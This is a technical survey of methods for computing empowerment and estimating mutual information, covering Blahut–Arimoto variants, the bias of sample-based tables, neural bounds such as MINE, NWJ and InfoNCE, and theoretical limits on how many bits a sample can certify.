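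Merging works better when the world is small and the results of actions are certain. An agent on the open grid has 9.8 million possible ten-step action sequences but can reach only 221 cells, and a program can find those cells without trying every sequence. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses this shortcut in its grid world when movement is certain, and runs Blahut–Arimoto only when the agent may veer to one side.

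### Agents that react

A closed-loop agent with seventeen actions and only two possible observations has more than 10¹²⁵⁸ deterministic rules for choosing ten successive actions. Naiss and Permuter avoid listing them by maximising directed information over the probability of each action given the history before it. An early action affects what the agent can achieve later, so they can't maximise each step's contribution separately. Each round therefore works backwards, finding the best probabilities for the last action first, then for the action before that given what will follow, and so on to the start. Apart from this backward pass, the procedure is similar to ordinary Blahut–Arimoto and also gives upper and lower bounds. A maximum always exists because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the set of possible policies is closed, bounded and convex, and directed information varies continuously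 over it.

They tested the method on the trapdoor channel, a box that holds one bit. At each step the sender inserts another bit, and one of the two comes out at random while the other stays inside. The exact capacity with feedback is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, about 0.6942 bits per step. The algorithm gave an average of 0.6707 bits per step over twelve steps. The increase in total information from eleven steps to twelve was 0.6942 bits, a much better estimate because subtracting the two totals removes most of the effect of the starting conditions.

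The number of operations still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With A actions, B observations and n steps, each round takes about n²(AB)ⁿ operations, and the examples in the paper stop at twelve steps with two inputs and two outputs. For seventeen actions, two observations and ten steps, (AB)ⁿ is about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is far below the number of rules but about a thousand times the number of fixed sequences.

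### Continuous states

The position of a robot arm or the angle of a pole can take infinitely many values, so no finite table can list the outcomes. Jung and colleagues keep a finite list of actions but describe the outcome of each action sequence by a probability density, usually a bell curve with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Calculating D(a) then requires an integral, which they approximate by Monte Carlo sampling. For each sequence, they draw random outcomes, divide each outcome's density under that sequence by its average density under all sequences, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The remaining steps of the algorithm are unchanged.

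Every sampled outcome must be compared with every sequence, so the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, lengthening the horizon from three steps to five multiplies the computation by 625. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says the method requires too much computation for a robot to use while operating, and proposes a replacement. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) also notes that direct calculation requires a finite set of actions and that the computation grows exponentially with the horizon.

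Continuous states also require some noise. Without it, two actions that leave a pole a billionth of a degree apart count as fully distinguishable, and if every action sequence ends in a different state, the score is the logarithm of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise to simulations that have none, which they interpret as the limited precision of the robot's movements or sensors. Garg and colleagues add noise to actions for the same reason. Less noise makes nearby outcomes easier to distinguish and raises the score, so two scores for the same robot are comparable only if they assume the same noise.

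When the rules of the environment are unknown, Jung and colleagues learn them from observed transitions with Gaussian processes, which predict a value and its uncertainty. They fit a separate model for each action and each coordinate of the state. To look several steps ahead, they feed the mean prediction for one step into the model for the next and ignore the uncertainty. This tends to underestimate how widely the outcomes vary, which can make actions look more distinguishable than they are. They consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use, but it would accumulate over longer horizons.

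### Tables estimated from samples

Estimating the table from samples also introduces error in environments with finitely many outcomes. Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Optimization of Directed Information over Discrete Alphabets*, point out that Blahut–Arimoto methods assume full knowledge of the channel, which is often unavailable. Researchers usually try each action repeatedly and use the observed frequencies instead. The algorithm then finds the exact capacity of the estimated table, which may differ from the capacity of the real channel.

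Estimating the table from only a few trials can give the wrong capacity. In the lever example, the light stays off when the lever is left alone and comes on after half of all pulls. If an evaluator tries each action once, the estimated table shows perfect control and a capacity of 1 bit if the light comes on after the pull, and no control and a capacity of 0 otherwise. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, but the true capacity is 0.322. With ten tries of each action, the average falls to 0.334 bits, but individual estimates still vary widely. For example, the estimate is 0.25 bits if the light comes on after four of the ten pulls and 0.41 if it comes on after six.

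The upward bias is general because capacity is a convex function of the table. Random errors that cancel out in the table do not cancel out in the capacity. If the evaluator tries every action a fixed number of times, the average estimate is never below the true capacity. Chance differences between actions look like control, and the algorithm gives more weight to the actions that happened to look most distinctive.

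The Miller–Madow correction, a standard correction for entropies calculated from counts, indicates the size of the effect. As given in *PAC Learnability for Reliable Communication over Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2024), it adds (l − 1)/(2n) × log₂ e bits to the entropy of a variable with l possible values observed n times. Applying it to each entropy in the mutual information shows that, for an agent with no influence, the uncorrected estimate is too high by about (A − 1)(B − 1)/(2n) × log₂ e bits, where A is the number of actions and B the number of outcomes. If each of five actions is tried twenty times and the outcome is always one of five at random, the agent would appear to have about 0.12 bits of control, even with equal action probabilities. Maximising over the action probabilities raises the figure further.

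Error guarantees exist, but they can be loose. *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (2024) bounds the error for a modified capacity that considers only outcome distributions in which every outcome has probability at least η. If the absolute errors in each action's row of the table sum to at most κ, the error in this capacity is at most (κ/2) log(2eB/(η²κ)), where B is the number of outcomes. With five outcomes and both κ and η equal to 0.01, the bound is about 0.12 bits. This worst-case error is over a third of the lever's capacity.

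Closed-loop estimates need data on histories as well as actions. *Directed Information* (2026) reports that the error of estimates from counts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. This holds when the sets of actions and observations are finite and the true influence is above zero. If a history never occurs in the data, the evaluator has no frequencies for it and must leave it out or guess.

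### Reference values for learned estimators

Researchers still use exact calculation when the environment is small enough. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* uses Blahut–Arimoto to calculate empowerment for an agent whose state includes its beliefs about things it can't see. The algorithm also provides reference values for checking methods used in larger environments, where there is no exact answer to compare against.

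Song and colleagues compared their estimator for language-model agents with values calculated from counts in grid worlds and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Those values measure effective empowerment, which involves no maximisation. For the puzzle's potential empowerment, they sampled future states from each configuration, estimated the table from the samples and ran Blahut–Arimoto until the result changed by less than a millionth of a bit per round. A table estimated from samples is typically much less accurate than that threshold, so the reference values also contain sampling error. An exact table would also be feasible, because the four-disk puzzle has only 81 configurations and its rules are fixed. Tsur and colleagues similarly checked a neural search for capacity on channels whose capacities have established values or bounds.

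## Learned lower bounds on mutual information: MINE, InfoNCE and others

An evaluator of a language-model agent usually doesn't know the probability of each observation given each action, and has too few repeated trials to estimate it. The evaluator has only a log of actions and the observations that followed, in which almost every command and page of output appears once. Counting frequencies in such a log gives a useless estimate of mutual information. If no action or observation occurs twice in a million pairs, every action seems to determine its observation, and the estimate is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, even if the agent has no influence on what it observes.

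Neural estimators replace the counting with a training problem. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a density ratio:

I(A;O) = E_true[log r(a,o)], where r(a,o) = p(a,o) / (p(a) p(o))

E_true is the average over true pairs, meaning an action and the outcome that followed it. The ratio r compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Nobody knows r for web pages or files, but a network can learn it by comparing true pairs from the log with independent pairs made by shuffling the logged outcomes among the actions.

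Most of these methods use a variational lower bound, a formula that contains an adjustable function, usually a neural network. The formula's value never exceeds the mutual information, whatever the function, and training adjusts the function to raise that value. A low result may therefore mean that the agent has little influence or that the network is poor. The result also describes only the behaviour that produced the log, so it is a lower bound on effective empowerment and a looser one on potential empowerment.

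Logarithms below are natural, giving nats, except where the text says bits.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

The oldest of these bounds, published by David Barber and Felix Agakov in 2003, uses a decoder. This is a network that looks at an outcome o and assigns a probability q(a|o) to each action that might have caused it. The bound is:

I(A;O) ≥ E_true[log q(a|o) − log p(a)]

The right-hand side is the average that Blahut–Arimoto maximises, except that a trained network replaces the algorithm's use of Bayes' rule on a table. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive the bound by multiplying and dividing by q inside the definition of mutual information. The difference between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(a|o) from the true p(a|o), averaged over outcomes. This divergence is never negative and is 0 only if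 the decoder is exactly right.

In the lever example, where half of all pulls turn on the light and nothing else does, the mutual information was 0.311 bits with equal action probabilities. The ideal decoder assigns a pull a probability of 1 when the light is on and one third when it is off. A rougher decoder that uses 90 per cent and 40 per cent scores 0.263 bits. An overconfident one that uses 99 per cent and 1 per cent scores −0.67 bits, because its score falls sharply each time a pull fails to turn on the light. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is useless because mutual information is never negative.

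For each outcome in a batch, the program uses the decoder to compute the log-probability of the action that preceded it, then subtracts log p(a). It averages these differences over the batch. Training the decoder to raise this average is ordinary supervised learning.

The method requires the evaluator to know p(a) and the decoder to give probabilities that sum to 1 over all possible actions. Poole and colleagues point out that the distribution of the decoded variable is often unknown, and that such a decoder is hard to build when the variable is something like video. Actions are often simpler than observations, so it is usually better to decode the action from the observation than the reverse. An evaluator who picks the actions at random also knows their probabilities. For text actions, the decoder would have to be a language model.

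### Telling true pairs from shuffled pairs

A critic is a network that gives any pair a single score f(a,o), with no need for the scores to sum to anything. Poole and colleagues get from the decoder to the critic by choosing a decoder of a special form:

q(a|o) = p(a) e^f(a,o) / Z(o), where Z(o) is the average of p(a)-weighted e^f(a,o) over all actions

Z(o), the normaliser, makes the probabilities sum to 1. When this q goes into the Barber–Agakov bound, the unknown p(a) cancels and leaves E_true[f] − E[log Z(o)]. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so replacing the last term with the logarithm of the average of Z can only lower the result. This gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound, named after two mathematicians who published it decades before its use with neural networks:

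I(A;O) ≥ E_true[f(a,o)] − log E_shuffled[e^f(a,o)]

E_shuffled is the average over independent pairs. The first term rewards high scores for true pairs, and the second penalises high scores for independent pairs. The best critic is f = log r plus any constant, which adds equally to both terms and cancels.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, made f a deep network and called the method MINE. One training step runs as follows:

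1. Draw b true pairs from the data.
2. Draw b more outcomes separately, or shuffle those in the batch, and attach them to the same actions.
3. Average the critic's scores over the true pairs.
4. Average e^f over the shuffled pairs, take the logarithm and subtract it.
5. Adjust the network's weights to raise the result.

The gradient in step 5 is biased because it contains a ratio of two averages from the same small batch. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the denominator with a running average over recent batches. They prove that MINE converges to the true mutual information given enough data and a suitable network. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) explains that these two conditions conflict, because the network must be expressive to approximate well but restricted to keep the sampling error small.

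The Donsker–Varadhan formula is a lower bound on mutual information when its averages are exact, but MINE estimates them from finite batches. The logarithm of a batch average tends to be too small, and MINE subtracts it, so the estimate tends to be too large. Poole and colleagues conclude that a MINE estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. With a perfect critic, the estimate averaged over many batches is above the true value. A critic that has memorised the true pairs it trained on can also inflate the estimate, so the evaluator should compute the final estimate on fresh data.

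The NWJ bound, which XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan published in 2010, removes the logarithm. For any positive z, log z is at most z/e. Applying this to the normaliser gives:

I(A;O) ≥ E_true[f(a,o)] − E_shuffled[e^(f(a,o) − 1)]

To estimate the NWJ bound, a program processes the batch as for MINE but averages e^(f − 1) and subtracts that average without taking its logarithm. For a fixed critic, the estimate and its gradients are then unbiased, but the critic has to get the overall level of its scores right because the only optimum is f = 1 + log r. For the lever, this critic gives the correct 0.216 nats (0.311 bits). If every score is 1 too low, the NWJ value falls to −0.15 nats, and if every score is 2 too high, it falls to −4.17 nats. Under Donsker–Varadhan, all three critics give 0.216 nats. Belghazi and colleagues show that, for any fixed critic, the Donsker–Varadhan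 value is at least as high as the NWJ value.

### Picking the true outcome from K candidates

InfoNCE began as a training objective for learning useful representations of images, speech and text. Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced it in 2018. The critic sees an action and K candidate outcomes, of which one really followed the action and the others come from elsewhere in the data. It has to pick out the true one:

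I(A;O) ≥ E[log (e^f(a,o₁) / ((1/K) Σ e^f(a,oⱼ)))], summed over j = 1 to K

Here o₁ is the true outcome, and the fraction inside the logarithm is K times the probability that the critic assigns to it. A critic that assigns each of the K outcomes a probability of 1/K scores log 1 = 0. A critic that always assigns the true outcome a probability of 1 scores log K.

A batch of K true pairs gives K such problems, because each action can use the other actions' outcomes as wrong answers. The program scores every action against every outcome in a K-by-K table, with the true pairs on the diagonal. For each row, it subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^f across the row from the diagonal score. It then averages the results over all rows.

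Poole and colleagues compare two designs for the critic. A joint critic processes the action and the outcome together, so filling the table requires K² passes through the network. A separable critic encodes each one separately and multiplies the two codes, which requires only 2K passes. In their tests, the separable critic generally did worse than the joint one with NWJ, while the choice mattered less with InfoNCE.

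They were also the first to prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound without relying on the approximation in the original derivation. The proof puts the batch average into the critic of the NWJ bound as a normaliser. The exponential term, which causes problems in NWJ, then averages to exactly 1 and drops out.

### Bias, variance and a thousand buttons

A larger version of the example with four buttons and four lights shows each method's trade-offs. Suppose there are 1,024 buttons, each with its own light, and the agent presses one at random. The mutual information is 10 bits (6.93 nats). Each method has a perfect critic and a batch of 64 samples.

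With K = 64 candidates, InfoNCE can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The true outcome's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction inside the logarithm, so the fraction is at most K however well the critic performs. The average estimate is 5.94 bits, and it hardly changes from batch to batch. It would be about the same for a thousand buttons as for a hundred thousand. Reaching 10 bits would take a K well above 1,024, and reaching 20 bits would take more than a million candidates.

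The NWJ estimate is correct on average but seldom in any single batch. On average, one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches a button with its own light. The density ratio is 1,024 for a matching pair and 0 for every other shuffled pair. About 94 per cent of batches have no match among their 64 shuffled pairs, and the estimate is 11.4 bits. Nearly all the rest have one match, and the estimate is −11.6 bits. Both NWJ and MINE use the average ratio over the shuffled pairs, but MINE takes its logarithm, so its estimate would be infinite in a batch without a match. Scoring all 4,032 mismatched pairs in the batch instead of 64 makes a match more likely, but the problem returns when the mutual information is a few bits higher.

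Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this is general. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of NWJ with n shuffled pairs is at least:

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true information in nats. The same expression bounds the variance of MINE when n is large. To keep the variance steady as the information grows, the batch has to grow exponentially. For the 1,024 buttons the formula gives 1,023/64, or about 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 nats (5.8 bits). An imperfect critic with less extreme scores would reduce the scatter, but its bound would be looser.

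Song and Ermon measured both kinds of error on pairs of correlated 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which the exact answer has a simple formula. The batch size was 64, so InfoNCE could not exceed 4.16 nats. Each cell gives the bias and then the variance:

| Estimator | True value 2 nats | True value 6 nats | True value 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.25, 0.04 | 2.31, 0.02 | 5.89, 0.00 |
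| NWJ | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.75, 1.36 | 2.97, 99.0 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.22, 0.36 | 0.22, 1.54 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.13, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.86, 0.51 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.32, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.34 |

SMILE is Song and Ermon's own method, described below. At 2 nats the estimators perform similarly. At 10 nats InfoNCE gives about 4.1 every time, while NWJ has a variance of 99, so its standard deviation is about as large as the quantity it is estimating. That variance is only a rough figure, because Song and Ermon also give NWJ a mean squared error of 28 in the same setting, and a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the variance if both come from the same runs.

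An evaluator using InfoNCE to compare two capable agents could find that both score close to log K and appear equal. With NWJ or MINE, their ranking could change from one batch to the next.

### Repairs before 2025

Poole and colleagues proposed a bound that lies between NWJ and InfoNCE. It divides e^f by a mixture of two normalisers:

w = α m(a) + (1 − α) q(a)

I(A;O) ≥ 1 + E_true[log (e^f / w)] − E_shuffled[e^f / w]

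Here m(a) is the batch average of e^f that InfoNCE uses, q(a) is a positive function that a second network learns, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives InfoNCE and setting it to 0 gives NWJ. Lowering α from 1 raises the ceiling from log K to log(K/α), so with 64 candidates and α = 0.01 it is 12.6 bits instead of 6, but the variance also rises. The best α depends on the batch size and on the true information, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. Poole and colleagues found that none of their estimators had both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch small.

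Song and Ermon's SMILE leaves the Donsker–Varadhan formula almost unchanged but clips e^f in the shuffled term, so that it stays between e^−τ and e^τ:

SMILE = E_true[f] − log E_shuffled[clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ)]

Clipping stops a single rare pair from dominating the average. The variance of the clipped average is at most (e^τ − e^−τ)²/4n, whatever the true mutual information is. (Song and Ermon's statement of this bound omits the square.) However, the clipped estimate is no longer a lower bound. Adding a large constant to every score raises the first term without limit, while the second can't exceed τ, so one can't train a critic by maximising the clipped formula. Song and Ermon instead train it as a classifier that tells true pairs from shuffled ones, and use the formula only to compute the estimate.

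The table suggests that most of the improvement came from the different training and the return to the Donsker–Varadhan formula, because SMILE without clipping already cut the variance at 10 nats from 99 to 1.54. The small bias was specific to the task. When Song and Ermon cubed one of the variables, which leaves the true information unchanged, the bias at 10 nats rose from 0.03 to 2.16 for τ = 1. They also tested the estimators on images, where the true value is unknown, by checking whether the estimate for two independent copies of a problem was twice the estimate for one. None of the critic-based methods passed except when very little of the image was visible.

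A later bound called FLO learns the normaliser instead of estimating it from the batch. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, add a second function u(a,o), which can share a network with the critic:

I(A;O) ≥ 1 − E_true[u(a,o) + e^−u(a,o) E[e^(f(a,o′) − f(a,o))]]

The inner average is over outcomes o′ drawn independently of the action. The best u is −log r, and with it the bound equals the mutual information at any batch size, so there is no log K ceiling. But with this u, the formula reduces to the NWJ formula with the best NWJ critic, including the average of density ratios over random pairs, so Song and Ermon's variance result applies to FLO as well. Guo and colleagues note that the average of −u over true pairs also equals the mutual information when u is optimal. That average contains no exponential,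 but it isn't a lower bound when u is imperfect.

### The anchor class

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) also average a learned log ratio in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, but first show that InfoNCE is a tight lower bound on a quantity other than mutual information, which they call the K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the information that a list of K candidates gives about which position holds the true outcome. It can't exceed log K, since there are only K positions. With the best critic, InfoNCE equals this divergence, so further training or a larger network cannot close the remaining gap to the mutual information.

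The gap exists even when log K is large enough. In an example with a true value of 2 bits, Ryu and colleagues put the highest possible InfoNCE value at about 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. These figures come from the formula I − log₂(1 + (2^I − 1)/K). They are slightly too low to be ceilings, because the proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The four buttons, whose true value is also 2 bits, are a counterexample. With K = 4, a perfect critic scores log₂(4/(1 + M)), where M is the number of wrong candidates that show the same light as the true one. Its average score is 1.32 bits with K = 4 and 1.97 bits with K = 64.

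The main conclusion still holds after the correction. The shortfall equals the divergence between lists that contain the true outcome somewhere and lists that contain only random outcomes. It is above zero for any finite K whenever the actions have any effect.

The second problem concerns the critic. InfoNCE compares candidates for the same action, so multiplying all their scores e^f by the same number changes nothing. Training therefore determines the density ratio only up to an unknown factor that may differ from action to action:

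e^f(a,o) = C(a) r(a,o)

Averaging f over true pairs would give the mutual information plus the average of log C(a). If C were 100 for every action, the estimate would be 6.6 bits too high, and the InfoNCE loss would not show the error.

The remedy, InfoNCE-anchor, is one additional answer in the multiple-choice problem: "none of these". Some lists contain the true outcome and others, the anchor class, contain only random outcomes. Writing rᵢ for the critic's estimated ratio for candidate i, the classifier's probabilities are:

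P(candidate i is the true outcome) = rᵢ / (ν + Σ rⱼ)

P(none is) = ν / (ν + Σ rⱼ)

Anchor lists make up ν/(K + ν) of the total, where ν is a positive parameter. If the critic multiplied all its ratios by 100, it would almost never predict "none", and its loss on the anchor lists would rise. The loss therefore fixes the scale of the ratios. Ryu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the only optimum is the true density ratio. The estimate of mutual information is then the average of log r over true pairs.

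The method needs no more data than InfoNCE. The program again fills a B-by-B table of scores from a batch of B pairs. For each action, it forms a candidate list by dropping one wrong outcome from the row and an anchor list by dropping the true outcome, so each list has K = B − 1 entries. It then averages the two losses with weights K/(K + ν) and ν/(K + ν). The experiments used ν = 1.

Several older methods are special cases. Setting ν = 0 removes the anchor and gives InfoNCE. With K = 1 and ν = 1, the task is to classify a single pair as true or shuffled, which is how Song and Ermon trained their critic. When K is very large, the objective behaves like a bound between Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ, and its position between them depends on the ratio of ν to K.

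Ryu and colleagues tested the estimators on Gaussian data, images of digits and film reviews, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits and 20 runs per setting. In their plots, InfoNCE-anchor stayed closest to the true value in all three domains. The version with K = 1 did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on the images and text, which suggests that comparing many candidates helps.

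They report exact figures for a different task, predicting which proteins interact. Each critic learned density ratios from known pairs and then scored pairs that included proteins it had not seen. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that an interacting pair gets a higher score than a non-interacting one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The ± figures are standard deviations over 20 runs:

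| Training objective | Kinase and target | Ligand and receptor |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE-anchor | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| True or shuffled (K = 1) | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Squared-error fit of the ratio | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| LMI, an earlier method for protein data | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.04 |
| Anchor with a spherical score | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.87 ± 0.05 |

The spherical version replaces the logarithm in the loss with another scoring rule that has the same optimum in theory. Its poor results show that estimators with identical guarantees can differ considerably in practice. The table is weak evidence of how well the estimators measure information, because its results depend only on the order of the scores. A critic whose ratios were all 100 times too large would get the same result, but its information estimate would be off by 6.6 bits.

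In a third experiment, Ryu and colleagues trained an image network and tested how well a simple classifier could use its representations. The classifier reached 65.98 per cent accuracy with InfoNCE and 65.74 per cent with the anchored version. The unknown factor therefore does not visibly harm accuracy when the aim is a useful representation, but it matters when the aim is to estimate the number of bits, as it is for empowerment.

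InfoNCE-anchor is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound, so an inaccurate critic can make its estimate too high. If the critic overestimates every ratio by a factor of two, the estimate is 1 bit too high, whereas the Donsker–Varadhan formula would cancel the error. For estimators that are guaranteed lower bounds, however, a theorem shows that the number of samples limits the largest value they can certify.

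### Conditioning on the current state

Empowerment is defined for a particular state, so its average over the states in a log is a conditional mutual information, I(A;O|S). Shuffling outcomes across all runs gives the wrong estimate of it. Suppose an agent starts each run in one of two locked rooms, with equal probability, and nothing it does has any effect. If the critic takes the room and the action as input, it can distinguish half the shuffled pairs from real ones because their outcomes show the wrong room. The estimate will be 1 bit, although the correct value is 0.

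The shuffled outcomes have to come from the same state. This is easy in a simulator that can return to a saved state and try many actions from it. In a log of a language-model agent, each state includes the whole conversation so far and normally occurs only once, so there are no other outcomes from that state to shuffle.

One way round this is to subtract. Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, use the identity that, for empowerment, reads:

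I(A;O|S) = I(O;A,S) − I(O;S)

The first term is the information that the state and action together provide about the outcome, and the second is the information that the state provides alone. Both can be estimated with ordinary shuffling. In tests on synthetic data, Mukherjee and colleagues found that taking the difference between the two terms gave better estimates than their other methods.

The errors in the two terms need not cancel, however. Consecutive observations of a computer are usually similar, so both terms can be large while their difference is small. Suppose the terms are 10 and 8 bits, so the agent's influence is 2 bits. InfoNCE with 64 candidates can give at most 6 bits for each term, so the estimated difference could be close to 0. An estimator that got the first term right but gave 6.5 bits for the second would overestimate the influence as 3.5 bits. The difference between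 two lower bounds is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the influence, and if the two errors are independent, their variances add.

Another approach takes the shuffled outcomes from similar states. For each entry in the log, the program finds the k nearest states and uses the outcomes that followed them. *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (2020) reports that a larger k made the estimates worse when the number of samples was fixed, and that more samples generally improved them when k was fixed. With a large k, the neighbours are less alike, so the critic can again treat differences between states as effects of the action.

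Mukherjee and colleagues also tried training a generative network to produce plausible outcomes for each state. If the generated outcomes are unrealistic, the critic can tell them from real ones without using the action, which inflates the estimate. They show that, in theory, subtracting a second divergence, between real and generated outcomes given the state alone, corrects this exactly, but in practice the result is again a difference of two estimates.

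The Barber–Agakov bound avoids both shuffling and subtraction. Its conditional form is:

I(A;O|S) ≥ E_true[log q(a|s,o) − log π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s. An evaluator with access to a language model's token probabilities can compute π for any text the model writes. If the model writes private reasoning before it acts, the probability of the action alone is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, which is much harder to compute. The evaluator can compute an exact probability by treating the reasoning as part of the action, but the decoder then has to predict the reasoning too.

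With feedback, directed information is a sum of conditional terms, one for each step, and training a separate critic for every step would take a lot of computation. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) deals with a similar sum in training a network to choose a series of scientific experiments, each depending on earlier results. It proves that a single critic, which scores an unknown quantity against the complete history of experiments and results, gives NWJ and InfoNCE bounds on the total information gained. These bounds measure what the experimenter learns about the world, so they don't directly measure an agent's influence. But the same construction fits the skill-based version of empowerment, where an evaluator picks an instruction at random and the critic scores it against the whole trajectory. Because the instruction is fixed before the episode begins,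 later observations cannot affect it, and ordinary mutual information remains valid even though the agent reacts at every step.

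## How many samples a reliable estimate needs

InfoNCE can't exceed log K, and NWJ and MINE give erratic results when the mutual information is large. A better formula might avoid these faults, but McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee from a small sample that the mutual information is large without assuming something about the distribution.

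Their theorem covers any rule that turns N samples into a number and gives a valid lower bound at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96 per cent, the number is no higher than:

2 ln N + 5 nats

A million samples can therefore certify at most 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. Doubling the number of samples raises this limit by only 2 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ samples.

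These ceilings are low for an agent that writes text. Suppose an agent types a random string of 1,000 binary digits and then sees it on the screen. Its actions and observations share 1,000 bits of information, but an evaluator with a log of 10,000 runs can certify at most 34 bits.

### Why the sample can't show more

All 10,000 strings in the log would be different. If the agent instead picked each string from a fixed list of a billion, they would still all be different about 95 per cent of the time, but the mutual information would be just under 30 bits. A rule that is valid for every distribution has to allow for this possibility, so it can't report 1,000 bits.

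McAllester and Stratos turn this into a general proof. They take any distribution with a very large number of possible values, keep the most likely ones, and replace the rest with a limited set of equally likely values. The altered distribution has 2kN² values, where k is a constant that controls the probability of error. A rare value seldom occurs twice in N draws from either distribution, so the pattern of repeats usually can't reveal the change. The entropy of the altered distribution is at most ln(2kN²), or 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed the joint entropy of the action and observation.

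They also prove a stricter limit for methods that treat mutual information as a divergence between two distributions. One is the distribution of true pairs, p, and the other is the distribution of shuffled pairs, q. Suppose a method knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. The proof mixes a small share of p into q:

q′ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

The ratio p/q′ is now at most N everywhere, so the divergence of p from q′ is at most ln N, however large p's divergence from q was. But the probability that N samples from q′ include none from the added share is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least one quarter. When that happens, the samples are indistinguishable from samples from q.

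Let δ be the method's permitted error rate. If the method reported more than ln N on more than 4δ of the samples from q, it would also report more than ln N on more than δ of the samples from q′, where that answer is wrong. Its guarantee rules this out, so it reports at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For a million samples, ln N is 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits.

These results contradict a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, which states that the number of samples MINE needs for a given accuracy grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misused Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the range of the quantity averaged. MINE averages e^f, but the proof used the range of the critic's score f. If the scores run from 0 to 20, e^f runs from 1 to about 485 million. With the correct range, the number of samples required grows exponentially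 with the largest score.

### Estimates without a guarantee

The theorem rules out a guarantee of accuracy that holds for every distribution, but an estimate can still be accurate. A researcher can therefore give up the guarantee or make assumptions about the distribution.

McAllester and Stratos try the first option with a difference-of-entropies estimator, which estimates H(O) and H(O|A) separately and subtracts the second from the first. One model learns to predict observations, and another learns to predict them from the actions. Each model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual observation. The average loss contains no exponential, and it estimates a cross-entropy, which is never below the true entropy. If no single loss can exceed F, the average over N fresh samples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. The sampling error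 therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N even when the entropy is large.

The drawback is that the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A poor model of the observations makes the estimate too high, while a poor model of the observations given the actions makes it too low.

McAllester and Stratos compared the estimators on correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, training each for 3,000 steps with 128 samples per step. The values are in nats, and ln 128 is 4.85:

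| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose each one's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which an evaluator can't do without knowing that value. The Gaussian models also had the correct form for the data, though the logistic models performed about as well without it.

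The same estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. Nobody knows the true values, but shuffled pairs, which should give about 0, gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, so errors of a few bits occur even in the easiest case. An error of that size would be small compared with 120 bits but would hide an agent's influence of 1 or 2 bits.

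In *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, Ni and Lotz (2025) try to make the two errors cancel by using a single network for both entropies. Switching off the connections from one variable to the other turns the conditional model into the unconditional one. This makes the two models more alike but does not restore a guarantee.

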